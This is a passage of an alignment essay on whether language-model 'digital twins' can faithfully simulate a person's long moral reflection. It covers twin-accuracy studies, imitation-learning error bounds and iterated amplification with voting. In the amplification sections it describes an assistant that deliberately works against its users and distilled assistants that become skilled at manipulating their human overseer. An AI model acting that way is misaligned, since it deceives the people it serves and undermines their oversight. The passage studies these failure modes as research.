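The participants also ranked the three comments by how convincing they found them. The models' rankings were essentially unrelated to theirs, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.02. People disagreed with one another about which comments were convincing, whereas each model ranked much the same comments highly no matter whom it was simulating.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, studied how accurately models simulate a change of mind. They used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other hadn't. Eight models judged every reply separately, and their error rates ranged from 41% (GPT-5.5) to 46%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models had no information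 about the posters beyond the post itself, so a simulation built from a long interview with a person might be more accurate.

Some of the errors consistently went in one direction. Replies that brought in new material were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade the models. Purely emotional replies persuaded people 42% of the time and the models 24% of the time, though there were only about 60 such replies. If the model of Nadia responds too weakly to emotional appeals, every moving story about a lost language will leave the weight the simulated Nadia gives to freedom slightly too high. Comparing it with a second model might not reveal the problem, because the models agreed with one another considerably more than with people.

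Engineers could try to measure such a bias and subtract it, but the bias may change with the instructions. When Chen and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer as the poster, it was far too easily persuaded. Of its judgments, 38% were false changes of mind and 8% were missed ones. The bias reversed when they instead told it to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, with 9% false changes and 38% missed ones.

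### Simulated people in company

In CEV, simulated people would influence one another, so it matters how accurately twins respond to other people's opinions. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, repeated an experiment in which people rated political statements, saw other participants' ratings and could then revise their own. They used 12 openly available models and twins of 341 participants, with three rounds each. In 11 of the 12 models, the twins moved toward the group more strongly than people did, and in eight of those the difference was statistically significant. The twins had to guess the participants' initial ratings and often guessed wrong, so the result combines errors in the initial ratings with errors in how the twins revised them.

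Excess conformity is a bias toward whatever the people around you think. If Nadia's simulated companions valued freedom more than she does, each conversation would move her too far toward their view. Conformity would also make two slightly different copies of her converge if they had the same companions, so L would look smaller than it is.

The test closest to reflection under good conditions comes from South Korea, where a citizens' panel considered in 2017 whether to resume construction of two nuclear reactors. The panel studied arguments from both sides and then deliberated for three days. Among those who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after the study materials and 59.2% after the deliberation.

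Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tried to reproduce this with six models, including GPT-6-sol. For each model, they built 498 twins from real survey records, gave them summaries of both sides' arguments and had them debate in groups of six. Initial support ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. The debates moved it by up to 18 points, although the real deliberation had moved it by only 0.1. With Qwen 3.8 Flash, for example, support fell from 89% to 61% after the summaries and to 43% after the debates. All six models were biased in the same direction, ending with a majority against resuming construction and with support 10 to 29 points lower than in the real panel.

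Most of the movement didn't depend on the other participants. Twins that saw only their own earlier remarks ended within 9 points of those that had debated. The twins also gave an argument less weight when it came from a fellow participant than when it had no source. This is compatible with the conformity result, because that experiment showed twins other people's ratings rather than their arguments. In a related experiment, a one-line reminder of their starting position sharply reduced how often the twins changed sides. How readily a simulated person changes their mind can therefore depend on a detail of the prompt that has no counterpart in the real person.

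These twins were crude, with only five facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and their short debates lacked the experts and moderators of the real sessions. A twin built from a long interview might have held its position better, but nobody has tried one on this panel.

### From opinions to moral reflection

Penalty shootouts and reactor policy are very different from the questions in an idealized-value target. The participants in these studies mostly read for a few minutes, and few were reconsidering anything central to their lives. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) did test moral reasoning, by asking three small models to answer differently framed versions of the same moral dilemmas from a single ethical standpoint. They found contradictions in up to 78% of the pairs of answers. But people contradict themselves too, and the study had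 no human participants for comparison, so the result doesn't give an estimate of ε.

Newer models may do better, but progress has been slow so far. The twins that Park and colleagues built from interviews alone reached 85% of retest accuracy with GPT-4o and 87% with Claude Opus 5.5, though the two versions may not be strictly comparable. Ahn and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were no better than the older GPT-4.1 at telling people apart. In tests by Pohl and colleagues, larger models generally made smaller errors on individuals but were not consistently less biased.

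None of these studies follows the same people through many successive updates on one topic, which would show whether a twin's errors keep the same direction from one update to the next. The Korean panel came closest, since its members answered the same question at several stages, but the organizers released individual answers only from the first survey, so researchers cannot compare any member's sequence of answers with a twin's.

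## What imitation learning shows about compounding error

Nobody has followed a digital twin and its person through a long chain of updates, but engineers have done something similar with robots and video games for decades. In imitation learning, a program records what an expert does in each situation, learns to predict the expert's actions, and then takes over. Each action changes the situation the program faces next, just as each of the simulated Nadia's thoughts changes the state of mind in which she has the next one. The field has exact theorems about how small errors grow, but the results vary widely with the assumptions, so applying them to reflection requires knowing which assumptions hold there.

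### Learning to drive by watching

The simplest method is behavior cloning, which trains a model to copy an expert's recorded actions and then runs it with no further access to the expert. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a program that learned to steer a car in a video game this way. The program recorded screen images and steering angles while a person drove around the track, then fitted a simple formula to predict the angle from the image. The formula predicted the person's steering well, even on images it had not seen in training. But when the program used it to drive, the car left the track three or four times a lap, and more recordings of the same kind never fixed this.

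A good driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings contain very few images from the edge. Sooner or later the learner steers slightly wrong and the car moves toward the edge. The image is now unfamiliar, so the next prediction is likely to be worse, and the car goes further off course. This mismatch between the situations in the expert's recordings and those the learner's own driving produces is called distribution shift.

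A learner may also rely on the wrong cue. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the example of a car approaching a yellow light. A driver's action is almost always the same as it was a moment earlier, so a learner can predict it well by repeating the previous action. If the learner wrongly accelerates once, that mistake becomes a cue to accelerate again. A twin of Nadia that reads its own transcript could fail in the same way. People mostly keep their views, so "the same as last time" is usually a good prediction, but a twin that relied on it would keep any wrong view it acquired.

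### Where the quadratic bound comes from

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the cost of such mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the learner picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. The learner's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

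Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the argument. In the worst case, a single mistake leaves the learner lost, and it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step. The first mistake happens at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and spoils T − t + 1 steps, so the expected cost is

ε·T + ε(1 − ε)·(T − 1) + … + ε(1 − ε)ᵀ⁻¹·1 ≤ ε·T(T + 1)/2 ≤ T²ε.

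One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps a mistake can spoil.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the exact sum gives an average of about 4.9 steps off course for a learner that never recovers. If the learner recovers immediately, each mistake affects only its own step, and the average is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. If recovery takes ten steps, the average is about 1. Over 1,000 steps, a learner that never recovers spends an average of 368 off course, while one that recovers immediately spends 1. Bagnell therefore suggests reading T as an effective horizon, the length of time over which a mistake can still do damage, instead of the number of decisions in the task.

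The bound describes what can happen to a learner with a given error rate, but it doesn't show that the error rate has to be that high. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example, behavior cloning copies the expert perfectly after a single demonstration.

### Asking the expert what to do

When the learner reaches situations the expert never showed it, the obvious remedy is to ask the expert what to do in them. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) does this with an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner is first trained by behavior cloning, then performs the task itself, and the expert records what they would have done in each situation it reached. DAgger adds these answers to the earlier data, retrains the learner on everything, and repeats the process.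 The training data gradually come to include the situations the learner's mistakes lead to and how the expert would recover from them.

The extra cost is now at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In a run where the learner acts for the first k steps and the expert acts for the rest, letting the learner act for one more step raises the expected cost only if it makes a mistake at that step, and then by at most u. Replacing the expert with the learner for the whole run takes T such changes. Each adds at most u times the error rate at that step, so together they add at most uTε.

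When the expert can get back on course within a few steps of any mistake, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. Researchers call this condition recoverability. With ε = 0.001, T = 100 and u = 5, the bound is 0.5 steps. When a mistake is irreparable, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T. The guarantee also requires that some policy (a rule for choosing actions) available to the learner does well on all the situations DAgger collects.

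Bagnell reports that in the driving game, DAgger soon brought the number of falls close to zero with the same number of examples from the teacher. It also taught a small aircraft to fly between trees almost as well as a human pilot. Most of the remaining crashes happened because the aircraft had no memory. It would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one.

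### When asking doesn't help

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no method can beat the quadratic rate on every problem. They assume that the task has a finite number S of situations, that the expert may follow a different rule at each step, and that the learner does not know which situation an action will lead to. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. With N demonstrations, every learner loses at least about ST²/N on some problem of this kind. This holds even if the expert never chooses at random and the learner can ask the expert for the right action throughout N practice runs.

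The reason is that some situations won't come up in N runs. If the learner later reaches one of them, it has no data on what the expert would do or what its own actions will lead to. This doesn't contradict DAgger's linear bound, because the learner can't recover from a mistake in these worst-case problems, which makes u about as large as T.

A learner that knows where its actions lead can do better, because it can plan a way back from places the expert never visited. Rajaraman and colleagues designed a method that copies the expert's actions wherever it has seen them. Elsewhere, it chooses actions so that, overall, it encounters situations about as often as they occur in a second set of demonstrations. Its loss grows with T^1.5 instead of T², and Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, proved that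 this is the best possible rate in general. An AI would know the surroundings it simulates for Nadia, but not how each experience changes her mind. To steer her back on course, it would also need to know what state she should be in at step 900.

### Learning from whole demonstrations

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that under certain conditions, the error of behavior cloning need not grow with the length of the task. The results above had for years made the method look like a poor choice for long tasks. The paper analyzed training with the log loss, which is standard for language models. This loss is log(1/p), where p is the probability the learner gave to the action the expert took, so it is very large when p is close to zero.

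Their argument looks at whole runs instead of single steps. Suppose the learner and the expert start in the same place. Until their first disagreement they are in exactly the same situations, so there is no distribution shift yet. The probability that they ever disagree is therefore the same whether we follow the expert's run or the learner's. If a whole run can pay at most R, the learner's expected loss is at most R times this probability. Training with the log loss on n complete demonstrations keeps the probability small, and with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is no more than

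8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. The length of the task doesn't appear in this formula.

The dependence on T can drop out because longer demonstrations contain more evidence. Suppose a candidate policy makes a mistake at one step in a thousand. It would match a 10-step demonstration 99% of the time, so it would be hard to rule out. But it would depart from a 1,000-step demonstration 63% of the time, and five such demonstrations would expose it more than 99% of the time. The earlier calculation held ε fixed as T grew, but here longer demonstrations reduce ε.

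The result depends on four conditions:

- The expert's policy must be among those the learner can represent, which researchers call realizability.
- The total payoff R must not grow with the length of the task. If every step can pay up to 1, then R = T and the loss grows linearly.
- The policy class must not become more complex as the task gets longer. This usually holds if the learner uses the same parameters at every step. With separate parameters for each step and a payoff at each step, the quadratic rate returns.
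- The expert must be deterministic, always choosing the same action in the same situation. If the expert's choices are partly random, the loss shrinks only with the square root of n. With a payoff at every step, the learner may then need a number of demonstrations proportional to T².

Foster and colleagues also show that, under the first condition, questioning the expert does not generally improve on the log-loss method, although it can help when each step has its own parameters. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the cloned policy did no worse on longer tasks. Tests on generating text gave broadly similar but less clear results.

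Realizability is the condition that a model of a person is least likely to meet. Bagnell considers it far too strict in general. A model of Nadia would meet it only if some setting of the model's parameters reproduced her responses exactly, including those to arguments nobody has made yet. The errors of current digital twins don't suggest that we are close. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies learners that cannot copy the expert exactly. In that setting, interactive methods regain their advantage over behavior cloning.

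### Exponential error in a stable system

In these theorems, error is how often the learner fails to choose exactly the expert's action. That measure suits choices between buttons or words, but not a steering angle or Nadia's weight on freedom, because a learner can get such numbers very nearly right every time while almost never matching them exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors in continuous actions like these can grow exponentially, even when the task looks easy.

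In their setting, disturbances die out exponentially fast, whether the expert controls the system or nobody does. The expert is deterministic and smooth, meaning that small changes in the situation cause only small, gradual changes in its action. The learner has only noiseless demonstrations and does not know how the system responds to its actions. Its policy must also be smooth and depend only on the current situation, and any randomness it adds must be of the same kind in every situation. For some problems that meet these conditions, the learner's error when its policy is used for T steps is at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ times the lowest error achievable in situations the expert encounters, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, 1.05ᵀ is about 130, so if we ignore the constant, an error of 0.001 becomes 0.13.

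The proof uses two systems that look identical in every demonstration and differ only in how they respond to errors in a direction the expert never moves in. Both systems shrink these errors when left alone, but the first does so only because that direction is coupled to another one. The expert's demonstrated actions cancel the coupling, so the expert needs an extra correction for errors in the unexplored direction. The right correction has opposite signs in the two systems, and no demonstration shows it.

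The learner copies the part it has seen and guesses the rest. In one numerical example, each step multiplies its error by 1.2 + a in the first system and by −0.95 + a in the second, where a is the learner's correction. The expert would remove the error at once by choosing −1.2 in the first system and 0.95 in the second. A learner that can't tell the systems apart must use the same a in both, and no single value brings both factors between −1 and 1, because they are always 2.15 apart. The best compromise lets the error grow by 7.5% at every step.

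This is consistent with the recurrence for dₜ, in which a growth factor below 1 bounds the total error, because ε there was the largest error the model could make from any state it might reach. Behavior cloning only controls the error in states the expert visited, and the error per step can increase as the learner moves away from them. So even if Nadia's own reflection shrinks differences, a simulation trained only on her past might enlarge them.

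Ordinary tests may not detect the problem. In one of Simchowitz and colleagues' experiments, the learner's predictions on held-out data kept improving during training while its performance in use got worse. Random actions eventually did better than every policy the learners produced, because the system was stable and random actions didn't destabilize it.

Some methods avoid the exponential growth. A learner that knows how the system responds can restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. In the experiments, committing to four or eight actions at a time instead of reacting at every step also helped. Behavior cloning also works if the expert's demonstrations vary enough to show how the expert handles small departures in every direction. But if the system is unstable when left alone, the error can grow like 2ᵀ, and no method that relies on demonstrations alone can prevent it.

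Researchers could spread out the data on Nadia by recording how she responds after reading very different books, or after spending a week defending a position she rejects, rather than interviewing her for longer about her present views. They would then know something about how she thinks in states near her usual path, but this would cover only the states she can reach today.

### An expert nobody can ask

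DAgger would be a natural way to correct a simulation of Nadia. Whenever the simulation reached a new state of mind, the AI would ask the real Nadia what she would think next. This is feasible for the first few steps. But by step 900, the simulated Nadia may have spent the equivalent of centuries studying ethics and the history of languages. The real Nadia can read a summary of that state of mind and say what she thinks of it, but she would be answering without having done that study. If the AI treated her answer as a correction, it would pull the simulation back toward her unreflective views. The AI is therefore least able to get usable corrections from her late in the reflection, when the model also has the least data.

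The horizon-free result of Foster and colleagues doesn't require asking the expert questions, but it requires complete demonstrations. Applying it to a thousand years of reflection would require demonstrations from people who had reflected for that long, and none currently exist.

Short records could still be useful if Nadia's thinking meets the condition about shared parameters. If one rule describes how she weighs an argument at step 9 and at step 900, each correction at an early step also improves the later ones. A few months of real reflection, with frequent questions, might teach the AI most of what it needs. But people who reflect for a long time may also change how they reason, for instance by giving up on intuitions or learning to distrust eloquence. If every stage of reflection has its own rule, the AI can learn little about the later stages from data on the early ones, and the situation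 looks more like the worst case of Rajaraman and colleagues. Idealized reflection is supposed to improve people's thinking, so it would be odd to assume that the rule never changes.

It is also unclear which of the theorems about growth rates fits a digital twin. A twin based on a language model produces words, which are discrete, and it reads its whole transcript instead of reacting only to the latest state. Both features take it outside the assumptions of the exponential result. But Nadia wouldn't choose the same words twice, so she is not a deterministic expert, and the weaker guarantee for random experts would be the relevant one. The answer the AI ultimately needs from her is also a matter of degree, such as 0.45 against 0.55. The exponential theorem is best read as a warning that a copy of a stable person may not be stable.

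The simulated surroundings add a further difficulty when they contain other people, as they do in CEV. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) treats the environment as a second agent to imitate, since it also responds to the learner. If a model of the environment learns only to predict the next step, its errors compound as they do in behavior cloning. Adversarial imitation instead trains the learner against a second model, which is trained to distinguish the learner's behavior from the expert's. The loss then grows linearly with the effective horizon rather than quadratically, because the method compares where the runs go and not just single choices. This requires real runs for comparison, and again there are none for conversations among people who have reflected for centuries.

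### Only the endpoint counts

A driving program is penalized for every second it spends off the road, but an idealized-value target depends only on where the reflection ends, so the error is calculated differently. The table uses ε = 0.001 and assumes that any mistake puts the simulation entirely off course.

| | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Expected steps off course, no recovery | 4.9 | 368 |
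| Expected steps off course, immediate recovery | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance of a wrong endpoint, no recovery | 9.5% | 63% |
| Chance of a wrong endpoint, immediate recovery | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With no recovery, the chance of a wrong endpoint is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ, which is never more than Tε. This bound grows with T instead of T² because it no longer matters how long the simulation has been off course. With immediate recovery, only a mistake at the last step can make the endpoint wrong, so the chance of a wrong endpoint doesn't depend on the length of the reflection.

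In this respect, reflection is an easier case than driving. If we score the endpoint between 0 and 1, reflection also satisfies one of Foster and colleagues' conditions, because the total payoff cannot exceed 1 however long the reflection lasts. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues found an even more favorable case, in which the loss doesn't depend on the length of the task. This case requires a payoff only at the last step, a learner that knows where actions lead, and an expert who behaves optimally. But the proof covers only problems with three possible situations, and without the assumption about the expert, the loss must grow with the length of the task.

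In a simulation of reflection, only the endpoint counts. A car that spends five seconds on the grass has still driven most of the lap, but a simulation that follows Nadia faithfully for 900 steps and then diverges from her has still failed. The most important comparison is therefore between the rows with and without recovery. At 1,000 steps, the chance of giving the AI the wrong goal is 63% without recovery and 0.1% with it. The theorems treat recovery as a property of the task that engineers can look up or measure. For a person's reflection, recovery would mean that the real Nadia, if put in the simulation's mistaken state of mind, would return on her own to the course her reflection would have taken.

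### Accumulating uncertainty instead of error

One hopeful reply is that a model of Nadia could estimate its uncertainty at each step and carry it forward. After a thousand steps, it would give a range for where she ends, such as 0.35 to 0.65, instead of the single value 0.55. An AI that took this range seriously would leave the language requirement alone. Errors would still compound, but they would make the AI more cautious instead of giving it a wrong goal.

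This works as long as the model isn't overconfident about how accurately it models people, and an unrecognized bias makes it overconfident. If it treats a bias of 0.0001 per step as independent noise, it reports an uncertainty of about 0.003 after 1,000 steps, when its actual error is 0.1. To report the right range, the model has to allow for the possibility that it makes the same error at every step.

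A simulation can also be too cautious. If its uncertainty grows until the range covers the whole scale, it is harmless, but the AI learns nothing from it about what Nadia would want.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) offers a more exact version of the idea, in which the learner hands the decision back to the demonstrator when it is unsure. The learner keeps a large set of candidate models of the demonstrator and updates their probabilities as it watches. At each step, it takes the most probable candidates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the learner asks the demonstrator to choose.

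Suppose the learner is still considering two models of Nadia when she meets a new argument. One model gives a 70% chance that she accepts it, and the other gives 40%. The learner accepts with probability 40%, the lower of the two. It rejects with probability 30%, the lower of the models' rejection probabilities of 30% and 60%. In the remaining 30% of cases, it asks Nadia. If the two models had agreed, it would not have asked.

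Most theorems about imitation assume that the learner can start again after each run, as a driving program can after a crash. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption, which suits reflection because one early mistake may change everything that follows. They prove that the learner queries the demonstrator less and less often over time. They also prove that if an event would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, its probability stays below a calculable limit when the learner takes over, even though the learner starts with no information about the demonstrator.

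One example is an imaginary travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The learner imitating the agent starts with about half a million candidate models. Over 32,768 time steps, it queried the agent about 487 times on average, or 1.5% of the time, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

The guarantee requires the true demonstrator to be among the candidates. The set can be enormous, for example every program that runs within a certain time limit, but a practical system would need a much smaller one. If all the candidates underestimate how strongly a moving story affects Nadia, they will agree, and the learner won't ask. The designers also have to choose how improbable a candidate may become before the learner ignores it. The right threshold depends on the probability the learner initially gave to the true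 model, which the designers can only estimate.

The bigger problem is that someone has to answer the learner's questions. In the travel agency, the agent is always available and knows her clients as well on the last day as on the first. In Nadia's case, many of the questions would come early, when she can answer them. But whenever the reflection reached a new kind of argument, the candidates would disagree again, and only a Nadia who had been through all the previous steps could settle the matter. Without her, the learner can't continue under the guarantee. It could stop, perhaps at step 140, and pass the unresolved question to the real Nadia, who might need a year to think about it. That would keep the simulation close to what she would actually have thought, but it would slow the reflection to human speed.

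## Errors in repeated distillation and amplification, and repair by voting

The real Nadia can't tell an AI what she would think after centuries of study, but she can spend an afternoon on a question. Christiano proposed building a long deliberation entirely from pieces of work that short. A real person can do each piece, so an AI can learn from her demonstrations and compare its imitation with what she does. But the result depends on a huge number of pieces, and an error in one can cause errors in every piece that relies on it.

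### Many afternoons instead of centuries

The ideal version is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". Suppose Nadia has one afternoon to answer a question, with the help of a question-answering machine. The machine gives the answer Nadia would give if she had an afternoon and the same machine. In effect, she consults copies of herself, who consult copies of their own, and so on without end.

If Nadia is asked how far a good future should preserve existing cultures, she might ask one copy how adults who grew up under a language requirement feel about it, and another how many languages have recovered without one. The second copy might split its question by continent. Nobody in the tree works more than an afternoon, but if everyone asks ten questions and the tree has five levels below the first Nadia, it contains 111,111 afternoons of work, which would take one person about 300 years.

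In 2016 Christiano considered HCH the best way he knew to specify a person's enlightened judgment precisely, though he saw many problems with it. If HCH defines the target, the tree's answer replaces the endpoint of the reference trajectory. If the target is instead what a single Nadia would conclude after centuries, the tree is only an approximation, and it can be wrong even if every copy is perfect. The tree divides the thinking among many copies, as a bureaucracy divides work, so no copy spends a year with an idea, and some changes of mind may require that.

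Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* (2018) offered $10,000 for evidence that his approach was doomed. A comment on it raises the related case of creative insight, where someone works on a problem for months and the solution suddenly appears. The person can't say how they found it, so they can't divide the work among copies. Christiano replied that if a system trained by trial and error can learn to be creative, amplification can too. He may be right about problems with recognizable solutions, but his reply is less reassuring about a slow change in what Nadia cares about.

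No computer can run an infinite tree, so Christiano proposed approaching it in rounds. Stuart Armstrong, in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, writes the loop as

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])).

H is the human, and A[n] is the AI assistant after n rounds. In amplification, H answers questions with the help of many copies of A[n]. This team is slow, but it answers better than H or A[n] could alone. Distillation then trains a faster model, A[n+1], to imitate the team, and in the next round H works with copies of A[n+1]. Each round adds roughly one level to the tree, but a call to the newest assistant needn't use more compute than a call to the previous one.

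Christiano compares this to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games. AlphaZero explores a small part of the tree of possible moves, trains a network to imitate the result of that search, and then uses the network to search deeper. A comment on the *Prize for probable problems* points out that AlphaZero, unlike Nadia's deliberation, can apply the rules of the game to any final position and determine without error who has won. However wrong its evaluations become, the next finished game provides a correct result to learn from.

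### How failures multiply

Suppose each call to an assistant fails 1% of the time, and a single failure spoils the answer. An answer that uses ten calls then fails with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If distillation copies this failure rate into the next assistant, an answer that uses ten calls to that assistant fails 63% of the time. After one more round, the failure rate is 99.996%. A much more reliable first assistant only delays the problem. If it fails once in a million calls, the failure rate still reaches 63% in the sixth round.

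In behavior cloning, the risk of error grew with the number of steps in the task. In repeated distillation and amplification, the number of steps behind each answer grows tenfold with every round.

One failure may not spoil everything. If a copy miscounts the languages that have recovered, Nadia may notice that the figure looks odd, or may not need it. But Christiano was mainly worried about a worse failure, in which an assistant works against the people it is supposed to serve. Nadia would be less likely to catch such an answer, because the assistant would choose it to do as much damage as possible.

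According to another comment on the prize, if every round adds the same chance of a serious mistake, a mistake eventually becomes almost certain. If the chance halves each round, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% and so on, the total never exceeds 2%. To keep the total risk small, each round has to be more reliable than the one before, even though its questions are less familiar. Christiano disagreed with some of the comment's description of his scheme but accepted this difficulty. The questions change as the rounds proceed, and the assistants need a guarantee that covers questions nobody can sample yet. He thought this was "clearly pretty hard", though significantly easier than the full problem.

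### Errors that every copy shares

Armstrong has no real objection to distillation, but notes that it may introduce small errors. Suppose these errors vary randomly from round to round, and in one round the distilled assistant gives freedom 0.01 too much weight. Nadia then consults 1,000 assistants and averages their views. If their errors were independent, the average would typically be off by only 0.0003. But all 1,000 are copies of the same model and share its bias, so the average is off by the full 0.01.

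Armstrong describes the process as "a random walk in the space of minds", with each step chosen by imperfect local criteria. If nothing corrected the errors, a hundred rounds with random errors of 0.01 each would typically leave the process 0.1 from where it should be, which is the distance between the Nadia who keeps the language requirement and the Nadia who strikes it down.

The walk may also be biased. Armstrong imagines that H asks several assistants for a plan and stops as soon as one produces a plan H likes. Distillation then favors assistants that quickly produce whatever H will accept. He expects that after a few more rounds, the assistants would be extremely good at manipulating H. H depends on them to summarize evidence and predict consequences, so a bias they all share is enough to steer H's decisions, even if they don't conspire.

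Missing information is another source of shared error. Nadia's answers draw on memories that the model imitating her has no access to. When she gives extra weight to an old woman's testimony because it reminds her of her grandmother, the model must infer the reason from the text of the question. It may learn that she trusts old people, or trusts testimony more than statistics. The next Nadia works with thousands of assistants with this error, and the model distilled from that team learns it again in new forms.

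Critics call this hidden error amplification. They accept that a group of assistants would catch an error that a good assistant can recognize. But if all the assistants share an error, none of them will recognize it. Comparing each assistant with its neighbors keeps it close to the group's current behavior, but the whole group can still drift away from Nadia.

### Three agents and a vote

Engineers make unreliable computers reliable by running a calculation three times and taking the majority answer. If each run fails independently with probability ε, the majority is wrong when two runs fail or all three do:

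3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³.

With ε = 0.01, this is 0.000298, so the failure rate falls from one in 100 to about one in 3,400. Taking the majority of three such majorities, which requires nine runs, reduces the rate to about one in four million.

Christiano proposed a version for deliberation in 2016, called reliability amplification. Three agents discuss the question, and each proposes an action. Each then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. He assumes that each agent is an adversary with probability ε and is otherwise trustworthy.

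If two of the three agents are adversaries, the vote is probably lost, but this happens only about 3ε² of the time. A single adversary is more common, occurring about 3ε of the time. Choosing a proposal at random would then pick the adversary's one time in three, which brings the failure rate back to ε. The two good agents therefore have to be better than chance at recognizing each other's proposals. Suppose ε = 0.01 and a single adversary's proposal still wins one time in ten. The total failure rate is then about 0.32%, a third of the original. If a single adversary's proposal never wins, the rate is 0.03%, the same as with ordinary majority voting.

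The table shows whether voting removes errors as fast as amplification adds them. It assumes that each round combines ten calls and then takes a perfect majority vote among three such combinations.

| Round | Start at 1%, no vote | Start at 1%, vote | Start at 0.1%, no vote | Start at 0.1%, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 63% | 13% | 9.5% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 99.996% | 86% | 63% | 0.00002% |

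Voting makes the assistants more reliable every round only if the starting failure rate is below about 0.35%, because each vote then removes more failures than the ten calls added. At higher rates, voting slows the decline in reliability but doesn't stop it. Adding voters raises this threshold. With nine voters in two layers, a starting failure rate of 1% would fall to 0.2% after the first round.

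Voting also costs something. The agents spend time arguing and criticizing each other that they could have spent on the question. Suppose a voting step divides the failure rate by R and lowers capability by Δ, while an amplification step multiplies the failure rate by R′ and raises capability by Δ′. Christiano's condition for overall progress is

Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

The left side is the capability gained per unit of reliability lost, and the right side is the capability lost per unit of reliability restored. If amplification adds 10 points of capability and multiplies failures by 10, and voting loses 2 points and divides failures by 30, the scheme makes progress. If voting loses 6 points and only halves the failures, restoring the lost reliability takes more than three rounds of voting and loses about 20 points, twice what amplification gained. Christiano thought the condition was quite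 plausible but "definitely not a sure thing".

### When the voters are unreliable too

The table assumes that nothing goes wrong in the vote itself. John von Neumann studied the more realistic case in 1952, for circuits whose every component sometimes fails. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, explain his result. A majority gate takes three inputs and outputs whichever value at least two of them have. Suppose each input is wrong independently with probability a, and the gate itself flips its output with probability δ. The output is then wrong with probability

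δ + (1 − 2δ)(3a² − 2a³).

When the gate's noise δ is 0.01, inputs that are wrong 10% of the time produce an output that is wrong 3.7% of the time, so the gate reduces the error rate. When δ is 0.2, the same inputs produce an output that is wrong 22% of the time. If δ is 1/6 or more, the output is less reliable than the inputs for any input error rate a below one half.

Inputs that are barely better than a coin toss show where the 1/6 comes from. A perfect majority vote multiplies their small advantage by 1.5. The gate's noise multiplies it by 1 − 2δ, which is 2/3 when δ is 1/6. The two effects then cancel, and with any more noise the vote shrinks the advantage.

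Von Neumann alternated layers of computation with layers of correction, and showed that this works when δ is below 0.0073. Hajek and Weller proved in 1991 that 1/6 is the exact limit for tree-shaped circuits built from noisy three-input gates, whatever functions the gates compute. Evans and Schulman extended the proof to gates with any odd number of inputs. With five inputs, the limit rises to about 23%.

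Even below the limit, repeated voting can't make a circuit perfect. If δ is 0.01, the error rate settles at just over 1%, because the last gate can always fail. In reliability amplification, a computer can count the votes without error, but the agents still have to judge the proposals. If three copies of Nadia misjudge proposals a fifth of the time, for reasons unrelated to the proposals' quality, adding another layer of voting copies won't help.

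All of this assumes that the errors are independent. Suppose that 1% of calls fail, and a tenth of those failures are on questions that every copy gets wrong. A majority vote of three then fails 0.12% of the time, four times as often as if all failures were independent. Adding more voters never gets the failure rate below 0.1%, so over ten calls the total is back to about 1%.

Voting makes errors more likely on questions that each copy usually gets wrong. If each copy has an 80% chance of getting a question wrong, the majority of three gets it wrong about 90% of the time. This could happen with the moving story about a lost language, if the model underestimates how much it would affect the real Nadia.

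### Why deliberation is harder than a circuit

All working copies of a circuit agree on its one correct output, but a question about values may have many acceptable answers. Christiano gives an example with 99 good answers and one bad one, from which each agent picks at random. If the agents with good answers can't recognize that they agree about anything, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and voting can't reduce the failure rate below 1%.

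When the answer is a number, such as Nadia's weight on freedom, taking the median is an easy way to limit the effect of an outlier. If three copies answer 0.44, 0.46 and 0.90, the median is 0.46. But the copies mostly pass one another arguments and summaries, which have no median.

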